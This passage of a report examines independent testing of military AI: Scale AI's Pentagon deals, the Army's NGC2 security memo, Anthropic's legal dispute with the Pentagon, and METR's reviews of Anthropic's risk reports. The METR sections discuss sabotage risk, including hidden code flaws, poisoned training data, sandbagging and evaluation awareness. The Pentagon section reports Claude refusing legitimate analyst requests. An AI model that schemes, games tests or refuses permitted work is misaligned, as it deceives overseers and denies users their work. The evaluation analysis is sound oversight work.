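Scale was also becoming a large supplier. The Washington Times (2025) reported in March that Scale's AI agents would be part of Thunderforge, a military planning project. That September, CDAO signed an agreement worth up to $100 million with the company, starting with a $40.7 million project to prepare the department's data, according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025). The agreement also covered a generative AI platform that the department could use to test models. Harris (2026) announced in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, a May post on the company's blog, that the agreement's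 ceiling had risen fivefold because demand had outgrown the original limit.

In 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale, as Bernama noted in its report on the larger contract. Meta now has, in effect, a claim to nearly half of any profit Scale makes, and it also develops language models that could be evaluated with the same tests as its competitors' models.

Scale might have qualified as an independent third party when it was writing tests for other companies' chatbots. It would not qualify if it assessed Thunderforge, and its independence would be hard to defend if it judged between Meta's models and Google's. The federal procurement rule on conflicts of interest is aimed at this kind of overlap, but it probably doesn't apply automatically to the 2025 deal, which is an other transaction agreement.

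The bias can come from the choice of what to test, even if nobody rigs the scores. Suppose Scale is deciding what a military benchmark should emphasise. If it includes many questions on military jargon, most commercial models will do badly, and the obvious remedy will be to train them further on well-prepared military data, which Scale sells. If it concentrates on whether tired officers notice mistakes, the remedy will be to train officers better or use the tool less, and Scale would have nothing to sell. Both benchmarks would measure something real. An honest employee could choose the first without thinking about the company's sales, because people who work with data tend to see problems as data problems.

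CDAO also has a conflict of interest. It hired Scale to design the tests, it buys Scale's services, and its job is to speed up the adoption of AI. A hard test would have been inconvenient for both CDAO and Scale. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) describe a wider trend of industry leaders helping to make policy on the testing and oversight of technologies they have a financial stake in. They also question whether the Pentagon can get enough data about proprietary systems to check them itself.

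The outcome of the 2024 work is unclear, because neither Scale nor the Pentagon appears to have published a finished framework, a benchmark or a model's score from it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* called the collaboration promising but treated such efforts as pilots that the Pentagon had yet to write into policy. A year after hiring Scale, the department still left generative models out of its guidebook on testing AI, which suggests that it had no procedures it was ready to require. In 2026 Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the Pentagon still relies on vendors' benchmarks instead of owning the methods and equipment.

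The work may be in use on classified networks, where some secrecy about test questions is sensible. But the Pentagon could publish the method and the names of the models tested without releasing the questions. It could also have one company design the tests and another run them, with neither allowed to sell the systems tested. This would be more expensive and would leave fewer bidders, perhaps far fewer, because many people with the right skills work for companies that want defence contracts.

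### The Army's "very high risk" memo

The third case is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that links soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders so they can share live data. In 2025 the defence technology company Anduril won $100 million to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. On 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office and the official in charge of authorising the prototype, signed an internal memo on its security.

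"We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote in the memo, as quoted by Stone of Reuters. Chiulli added that the Army couldn't verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could reach all the data on the system, so a supply clerk could in principle have read an artillery unit's target list. The system kept no record of what users did. Some applications added by other companies had serious vulnerabilities. According to ExecutiveGov, Chiulli also criticised an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

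Together, these faults would have let an intruder who took over one soldier's account read everything on the network without leaving a trail. The memo said that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy was likely to gain lasting access without being noticed.

Breaking Defense obtained the memo and published the story first. Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) followed on 3 October, and Palantir's shares closed down 7.5% that day. In a later version of the Reuters story, Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" of the programme, and Palantir said that no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform. Palantir's statement and the memo could both be true, because the vulnerabilities the memo described were in third-party applications.

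A few days before the story broke, Anduril had published an article praising the network's performance in a live-fire exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, where soldiers fired 26 missions with howitzers. The praise may have been accurate too, since a network can pass a fire order quickly and correctly while an intruder reads it. Anduril publicised the test that went well, as most companies would, and the public learned of the security findings only because somebody leaked them.

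In *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, the Army told Pomerleau that it had already dealt with several of the risks. *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, Particle.news' summary of the coverage, reports that Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said most of the problems had taken days or weeks to resolve and one application still needed work. These assurances come from the builder and the customer, both of whom wanted the programme to succeed. The Army has not published a second review withdrawing the rating.

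Later reports describe more checking. By August 2026, every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it joined the network, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Cybersecurity teams kept scanning the software while it was in use. Army Cyber Command had also spent a year assessing the network's defences alongside the trials and passing its findings to the developers. These checks are a reasonable answer to the complaint about missing oversight, and they suit software that changes every few weeks better than a single inspection would.

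Anduril kept the work despite the memo. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Army gave the company a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion in March 2026, and in June chose its Lattice software to carry the network's data, applications and AI models. The Army may have been satisfied with the repairs, or it may have been too committed to change suppliers. If the faults are gone, keeping Anduril was probably right, since an early review is meant to find problems while they are easy to fix.

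Chiulli had advantages that most outside assessors lack. He could examine the prototype, he didn't work for the people building it, and the system needed his authorisation. But his review was narrow. Like the Pentagon's clearance of ChatGPT, it concerned security, so an AI model on NGC2 could pass every scan that Axios describes and still mistake a bus for a troop carrier.

### British rules and the SIPRI study

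Other countries face the same problem with smaller budgets. In November 2024 the British Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, a directive on "dependable" AI that makes named senior officers responsible for how their parts of the ministry develop and use the technology. A supplier can provide evidence about its product, but an officer of the ministry has to answer for relying on it. These officers have a role similar to Chiulli's in the Army, but theirs covers ethical and safety risks as well as security.

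Goussac and Boulanin compared efforts to buy military AI faster in Ukraine, the United States and Britain, using public documents, interviews with officials and a closed workshop. The Canadian and Dutch defence ministries helped pay for the study. It found that states were working more closely with suppliers and buying in smaller, repeated steps, but it could not establish how they were applying their promises about responsible AI within the faster procedures. If researchers with access to officials could not find this out, members of parliament and the public are unlikely to do better.

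In their view, the promises already imply practical duties. A ministry has to ask whether it needs the AI system at all, keep enough independent capacity to test suppliers' claims, and make clear who is responsible for each decision. Closer collaboration can help a ministry decide whether it needs the system, because engineers and officers can work out together what the tool is for. But it makes independent testing harder if the officials who are supposed to question a supplier's figures have spent a year building the product with its staff.

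Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, the documents a supplier must provide and how testing will work. They want these requirements in place before a ministry invites bids, because adding them to a finished system is expensive. A requirement that a tool be "reliable" is too vague for a company to design to or a ministry to enforce. A ministry could instead set a limit of, say, two summaries in 100 that omit a unit's position, and check it by testing the tool on reports the company has never seen. Writing such a limit takes technical knowledge that many procurement offices don't have, and Goussac and Boulanin found that each state was trying to work it out alone.

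## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over what its models can safely do

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its Claude models, partly because it judged them too unreliable to run lethal weapons without human control. The Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. Safety disagreements between a ministry and a supplier usually stay private, but judges have described the emails, meetings and memos from this one in public rulings.

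### The reliability claim and the surveillance objection

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, in March 2025. Claude Gov's usage terms were looser than those for the public and permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

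Dario Amodei defended the two bans differently in his emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. This is mostly a claim about technical risk. A tester could check his claim about the error rate by running Claude through simulated engagements and counting how often it picks the wrong target, but the results would not show how many errors are too many.

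He argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This is a view about what the law should forbid, which no test can settle, and legislators have a better claim to decide it than a software company does.

The two arguments overlap a little. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, a fault a tester could measure. And Anthropic told the court that removing limits it considered essential would contradict its "deeply held values", so its objection to autonomous weapons was also partly about values. But a much better model would weaken the case for banning autonomous weapons and strengthen the case for banning mass surveillance, because it would be better at surveillance.

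### The Pentagon's case for "any lawful use"

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Michael explained the reasoning to investors in February, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon says it's getting its AI providers on 'the same baseline'*. He said that the department had signed the July 2025 agreements "without a lot of specificity" and now wanted to use the models more widely. The Pentagon has its own ethical principles for AI, and he insisted that its safeguards must override a company's. He said he could not take the risk of an AI agent suddenly stopping because of safeguards its developer had built in, which he called "extremely dangerous."

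Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. If that is accurate, it is a serious objection, because a commander under missile attack can't wait for Anthropic to answer the phone.

Another argument, based on democracy and much like the one Heidy Khlaaf makes against the labs, is that voters can remove a government that misuses force but not a company's board. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses when the military depends on that supplier.

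The Pentagon could have agreed that Claude was too unreliable to control a weapon, never used it for that, and still demanded the contract term. Hegseth came close to this position on 24 February, when he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He claimed the right to decide how much risk is acceptable, but did not dispute Anthropic's measurement of the risk.

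Amodei publicly acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered several times to help it switch to another supplier. A company that declines to sell for one purpose does not control what an army does if the army can buy elsewhere. In February 2026, buying elsewhere was difficult for classified work because Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks.

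### From the ultimatum to the new suppliers

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to national security.

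Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

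OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks on the night of 27 February. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had also offered Anthropic terms that week that included some of the company's own wording on surveillance and autonomy. Anthropic thought the department could still set those limits aside when it considered it necessary. OpenAI said it disagreed with the designation and hoped other labs would accept a deal like its own.

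By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for classified work. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that Google's contract gives it no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". SecurityWeek's *US Military Reaches Deals With 7 Tech Companies to Use Their AI* cites an unnamed source who said another company's contract calls for human oversight when AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously.

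Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers never raised Anthropic's concerns. Their silence in negotiations is poor evidence that their models are more reliable. Axios reported in February that executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of the concerns. OpenAI's published limits rule out using its models to direct autonomous weapons, and a Google spokesperson said that AI should not be used for such weapons without appropriate human oversight. The companies seem to have disagreed more about how hard to press these concerns with a customer than about what their models could do.

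### Why two courts reached opposite results

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
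| Interim ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Ruling on the merits | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She also found that nothing in Anthropic's conduct suggested sabotage.

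She also objected to the Pentagon's risk assessment. The department's regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to provide one before such a designation, but Michael wrote it himself while he was negotiating a contract with the company. He finished the four-page memo on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael said his office had taken over supply chain assessments for AI because of its expertise. But his role in the negotiations gave him an interest in how risky Anthropic appeared, just as Anthropic had an interest in how risky Claude appeared.

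The appeals court majority read the law before it more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as accepting that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but holding that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

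On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree to Anthropic's request because it had reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

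The surviving designation lets the Pentagon keep Claude off its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explained that the designation does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two bans Anthropic was defending in February, and he may have meant its ordinary commercial terms.

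### What evidence Anthropic offered

Amodei told the Pentagon that his view of autonomous warfare rested on Claude's training and testing. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Lin's account of the emails includes no error rate or description of a targeting test. Amodei was no more specific in his public statement of 26 February, saying only that some uses were beyond what "today's technology can safely and reliably do".

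The general claim has better support. The district court treated as undisputed that language models can give wrong answers their developers never intended, and that the danger grows when a model acts with little supervision. Judges who later sided with the Pentagon agreed. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They raised this as a reason for the Pentagon to be wary of Claude, but it is also a reason not to let Claude fire a weapon. The same concern applies to Claude's replacements, since the government conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model.

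However, calling a model "unpredictable" does not establish how often it fails. A source who spoke to Axios asked whether even a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behaviour would be too much. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less often than that would take about three million independent trials without a failure. A system making 1,000 targeting decisions a day, roughly Maven's pace at the start of the Iran campaign, would make a mistake about once every three years at a failure rate of one in a million, but ten a day at one in 100. Anthropic has not said which rate is closer to that of its models. A ship's crew facing a swarm of drones might reasonably accept an error rate that would be indefensible over a city, but the contractual ban covered both situations.

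Anthropic's position is also less cautious than it first appears. The company allowed Claude to help select targets as long as people made the final decision, which protects civilians only if those people catch Claude's errors. A single officer checking 1,000 targets over 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. The military presumably used more than one officer, but if Claude is too unreliable to act alone, how carefully they checked matters a great deal.

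No independent test of the reliability claim appears to be public. The Pentagon was well placed to run one, because it and the cloud providers test each new Claude model on realistic prompts and compare its answers with people's before the department approves it for operational use. Anthropic neither carries out nor supervises these tests. The published rulings don't give the results or show whether anyone tested Claude on autonomous targeting. The Army's 2024 trial of Maven didn't test the claim, because it measured image recognition rather than a language model's decision to attack.

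### What evidence the Pentagon had

The Pentagon offered no public evidence that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but it did not strictly need any because its argument was about who should decide. Its claim that Anthropic's restrictions might make Claude fail during an operation did require evidence, and the Pentagon had some.

Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Such refusals are a real problem for an analyst who needs a summary of an intercept about a planned attack. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) noted that Anthropic later resolved these issues. Separately, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had encountered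 refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial model.

Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic attributed the episode to a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic had taken to stop it.

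Michael's strongest claim, made to the court on 17 March, was that Anthropic would probably alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and cannot see what staff ask it. A week later Michael dropped the claim and wrote only about the risk in updates. The two contractual bans could not have stopped Claude in the middle of a battle either, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

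The concern about updates is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic trains each new version and could make it more restrictive, and the appeals court pointed out that the Pentagon can't keep using an old model forever. The department should be able to catch many such changes with its own tests, for example by giving every version the same few thousand military requests and counting the refusals. These tests would probably miss a rare refusal in a situation nobody had thought to test. That risk is a good reason for the Pentagon to keep a second supplier, which Michael told CNBC it had done. It is a weaker reason for Hegseth's order forbidding every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic, and government lawyers conceded to Lin that he had no legal authority to give it.

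### Candour, reputation and the next warning

The refusal is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up money over a risk it sees in its own product, since a company that cared only about sales would probably have signed and kept its doubts to itself. Amodei knew about the threatened penalty when he refused. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. The company told the court that, if the measures took full effect, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. These estimates come from a party to the lawsuit, but even a fraction of those losses would far exceed the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement.

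Refusing may also have been good business. Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company, and giving way in public would have damaged that image with customers and its own staff. Technology workers supported its refusal. Government lawyers pointed out that its valuation had risen since the dispute began, although Lin replied that her injunction had held off the harm. When Anthropic went public in November, a CNBC interviewer put its value at almost $2 trillion. Investors had many other reasons to buy the shares, and nobody could have been confident of that outcome in February, so the benefit to its reputation doesn't mean that refusing cost Anthropic nothing. But because Anthropic also stood to gain, the cost alone doesn't prove that its technical claim was right.

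Because Anthropic also objected to surveillance, an outsider cannot tell whether it would have given up the sale over reliability alone. A company with a moral objection also has a reason to present it as a technical one, because customers find claims about failure modes harder to dispute than claims about values. Anthropic could have answered that suspicion by publishing test results.

The designation may affect other companies more than it affects Anthropic. Henderson warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In a brief to Lin, 38 employees of major AI companies predicted that the measures would discourage professional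 debate about the technology's risks.

On the appeals court's reading, this fear is exaggerated because a company may report any danger as long as it accepts the contract term. The Pentagon could therefore still get candid forecasts from its suppliers. But Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press among the reasons the company's risk level had risen. In November, a think tank cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier AI in a brief supporting the Pentagon (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). That brief gives lawyers at other labs a reason to cut the most alarming statements from future risk forecasts.

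So far, the punishment has not stopped Anthropic from warning the government about the risks of its models. In April, while it was suing the Pentagon, Anthropic briefed senior officials on the hacking abilities of its new model, Mythos, before releasing it outside the company. It later gave government partners access. Anthropic had an interest in appearing cooperative, but the briefing still gave officials advance warning of what the model could do.

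The Pentagon could have rejected Anthropic's terms without a designation. Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier. Because of the designation, other developers now have to consider that if they make an unwelcome judgement, they might lose every customer that does business with the military, as well as the contract itself.

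## Anthropic's risk reports compared with METR's outside reviews

Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has published test results that would let an outsider compare their judgements of Claude. Anthropic's judgement can, however, be compared with METR's on a different subject. Anthropic writes risk reports in which it argues how dangerous its models are, and METR has reviewed several of them since October 2025, usually with access to material that the public hasn't seen. The two have therefore judged the same question from much the same evidence. The reports concern civilian catastrophic risk, such as a model that sabotages its developer's work, or AI that speeds up research so much that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone is ready. None of the reviewed sections measures how often Claude misreads an intelligence report.

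### The 2025 pilot report on sabotage

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company examined nine ways this could happen, including hidden flaws in code, poisoned training data for later models, and distorted decisions inside major governments. It concluded that the risk was very low, mainly because Opus 4 often made errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex work, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

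METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the report's conclusion but not every step of its argument. METR thought Opus 4 might reason "instinctually" towards bad ends without writing down anything Anthropic's tests would catch. METR also doubted the claim that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because such a model might be waiting for a better opportunity.

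METR saw much more than the public did. It read the unredacted report and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, interviewed employees, and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle on the report. It also had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on, but the answers remain private.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review lists three and nine, largely because Anthropic had fixed or answered many of the reviewers' complaints. Improving the report is a good reason to have a reviewer, but anyone who reads only the final versions will overestimate how well the company assesses itself without help. In 2026 METR began to publish two reviews of each report, one of the text it first received and one of the expected revision, and recommended that readers use the first.

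### Opus 4.6 and the evidence from public use

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main worry was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, because a model could behave well only when it suspects a test and so look safer than it is. The reviewers also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

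METR was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This was reasonable evidence for a reviewer in March, but Anthropic didn't have it when deciding whether to release the model. It would also be of limited use to a defence ministry, because civilian users don't normally give a model captured documents or target lists, and an incident on a classified network might never become public.

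### A sound conclusion from a weak staff survey

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered automated research. The company feared that a model able to do research by itself could rapidly advance dangerous fields, including AI. It judged the risk very low because Opus 4.6 could not replace even its entry-level researchers. Its main evidence was the survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

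The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at zero. If all 16 employees had put it at 40%, Anthropic could have reported truthfully that nobody thought the model met the threshold, but the risk would not have been very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

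Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic messaged those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think anyone had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Even a friendly follow-up skews the result if it goes only to people who gave alarming answers. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question too, and nobody asked them to reconsider.

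The missing answer that Anthropic counted as a no came from one of these five. The company decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. The mistake was small, but it favoured the company's conclusion, and a reader of the public report could not have found it. Even this correction depended on Anthropic telling the reviewers about the mistake.

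METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had ruled out full automation of research, but AI could greatly speed up the work well before that point. For example, models might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while humans chose only the overall direction.

METR's reviewers accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. METR had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have approved the report, and Anthropic could then have used the same survey for a later model that was dangerous.

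METR's review took two months, from 6 March to 8 May. It did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model whose hacking abilities Anthropic had described to officials in April. The model METR reviewed was therefore no longer Anthropic's most capable when the review came out.

### What Anthropic told the public and METR in August 2026

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said its most concrete tests were ceasing to register improvements. It also reported that AI was speeding up its research considerably but, in its view, had not yet doubled the pace. Doubling the pace is one test of the threshold in Anthropic's policy.

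Anthropic also gave METR a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

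METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But the reviewers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. They wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as the news site KSL reported.

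The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is below two, but it was misleading because it suggested that the threshold was some way off. The private version showed that it was too close to call. Anthropic and METR differed little on the facts. The larger difference was between what the company told METR and what it told everyone else, which only someone who had read both versions could have noticed. The public learned of this difference nearly three months later. Anthropic deserves credit for giving the private version to a reviewer that could criticise it in public.

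### METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a larger study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people.

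METR's reviewers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, detailed figures on training and computing power, internal surveys, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. They also conducted about 15 interviews and met often with two of the company's leading specialists on the question under review. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases because it was too sensitive. The interviews also excluded some sensitive topics.

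METR's main result was that scores on Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This figure depends heavily on the method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable choices gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Its staff disagreed about this, but most of those who worked on the project held that view.

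METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would speed up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, those who used the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reported. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't equal the gain for the whole company. In May METR had been similarly sceptical of a staff survey that suggested low risk, and it is a good sign that it discounts this kind of evidence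 whichever conclusion it supports.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the August review and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already. Five days after the assessment, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold.

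### Who chooses and supplies the reviewer

METR was inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, and Anthropic could have invited another evaluator or none. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts regard as a threat to independence, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Both companies had also sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in its negotiations.

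In October 2026 Anthropic set out three levels of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has this level of access and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. That chapter is probably the closest to a defence ministry's concerns, yet its reviewer has less freedom to publish than METR. METR could not easily take over this review, because it has acknowledged that it lacks the relevant expertise in biological and chemical weapons.

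METR is at the highest level. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings under this arrangement but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. This is an improvement on the May review, which Anthropic had the power to block, though it did not use it. (The 11-week assessment began earlier, under separate terms.)

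Even at this level of access, METR cannot see customer data, so it could not study what soldiers do with Claude. Anthropic can't see this either, according to its own account of how the Pentagon runs the model. An outside reviewer working at the developer therefore cannot replace one working inside the defense ministry.

Money is a smaller problem than METR's need for access. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text used to measure model use. In the 11-week assessment, it used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data. It could probably buy tokens instead, since donors had promised it about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. But only developers can grant access to their unreleased models and training records, and METR cannot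 buy it. Even an unpaid reviewer has some reason to be gentle if it hopes to be invited back.

### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic redacted the most when METR had seen the most:

| METR's review | Non-public material METR saw | What Anthropic withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, on sabotage | Unredacted report, internal critique, staff interviews | Small technical passages in its own report |
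| May 2026, on automated research | Survey questions, a supplement, written answers | Nothing from METR's review |
| November 2026, on acceleration | Training data, scores of unreleased models, about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR had judged the 2025 redactions justified. The redactions covered details of how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data. Competitors could have used those details, and publishing them would have done little for safety or transparency.

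The November redactions were much more extensive. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the public version. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended on redacted material. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the removed information.

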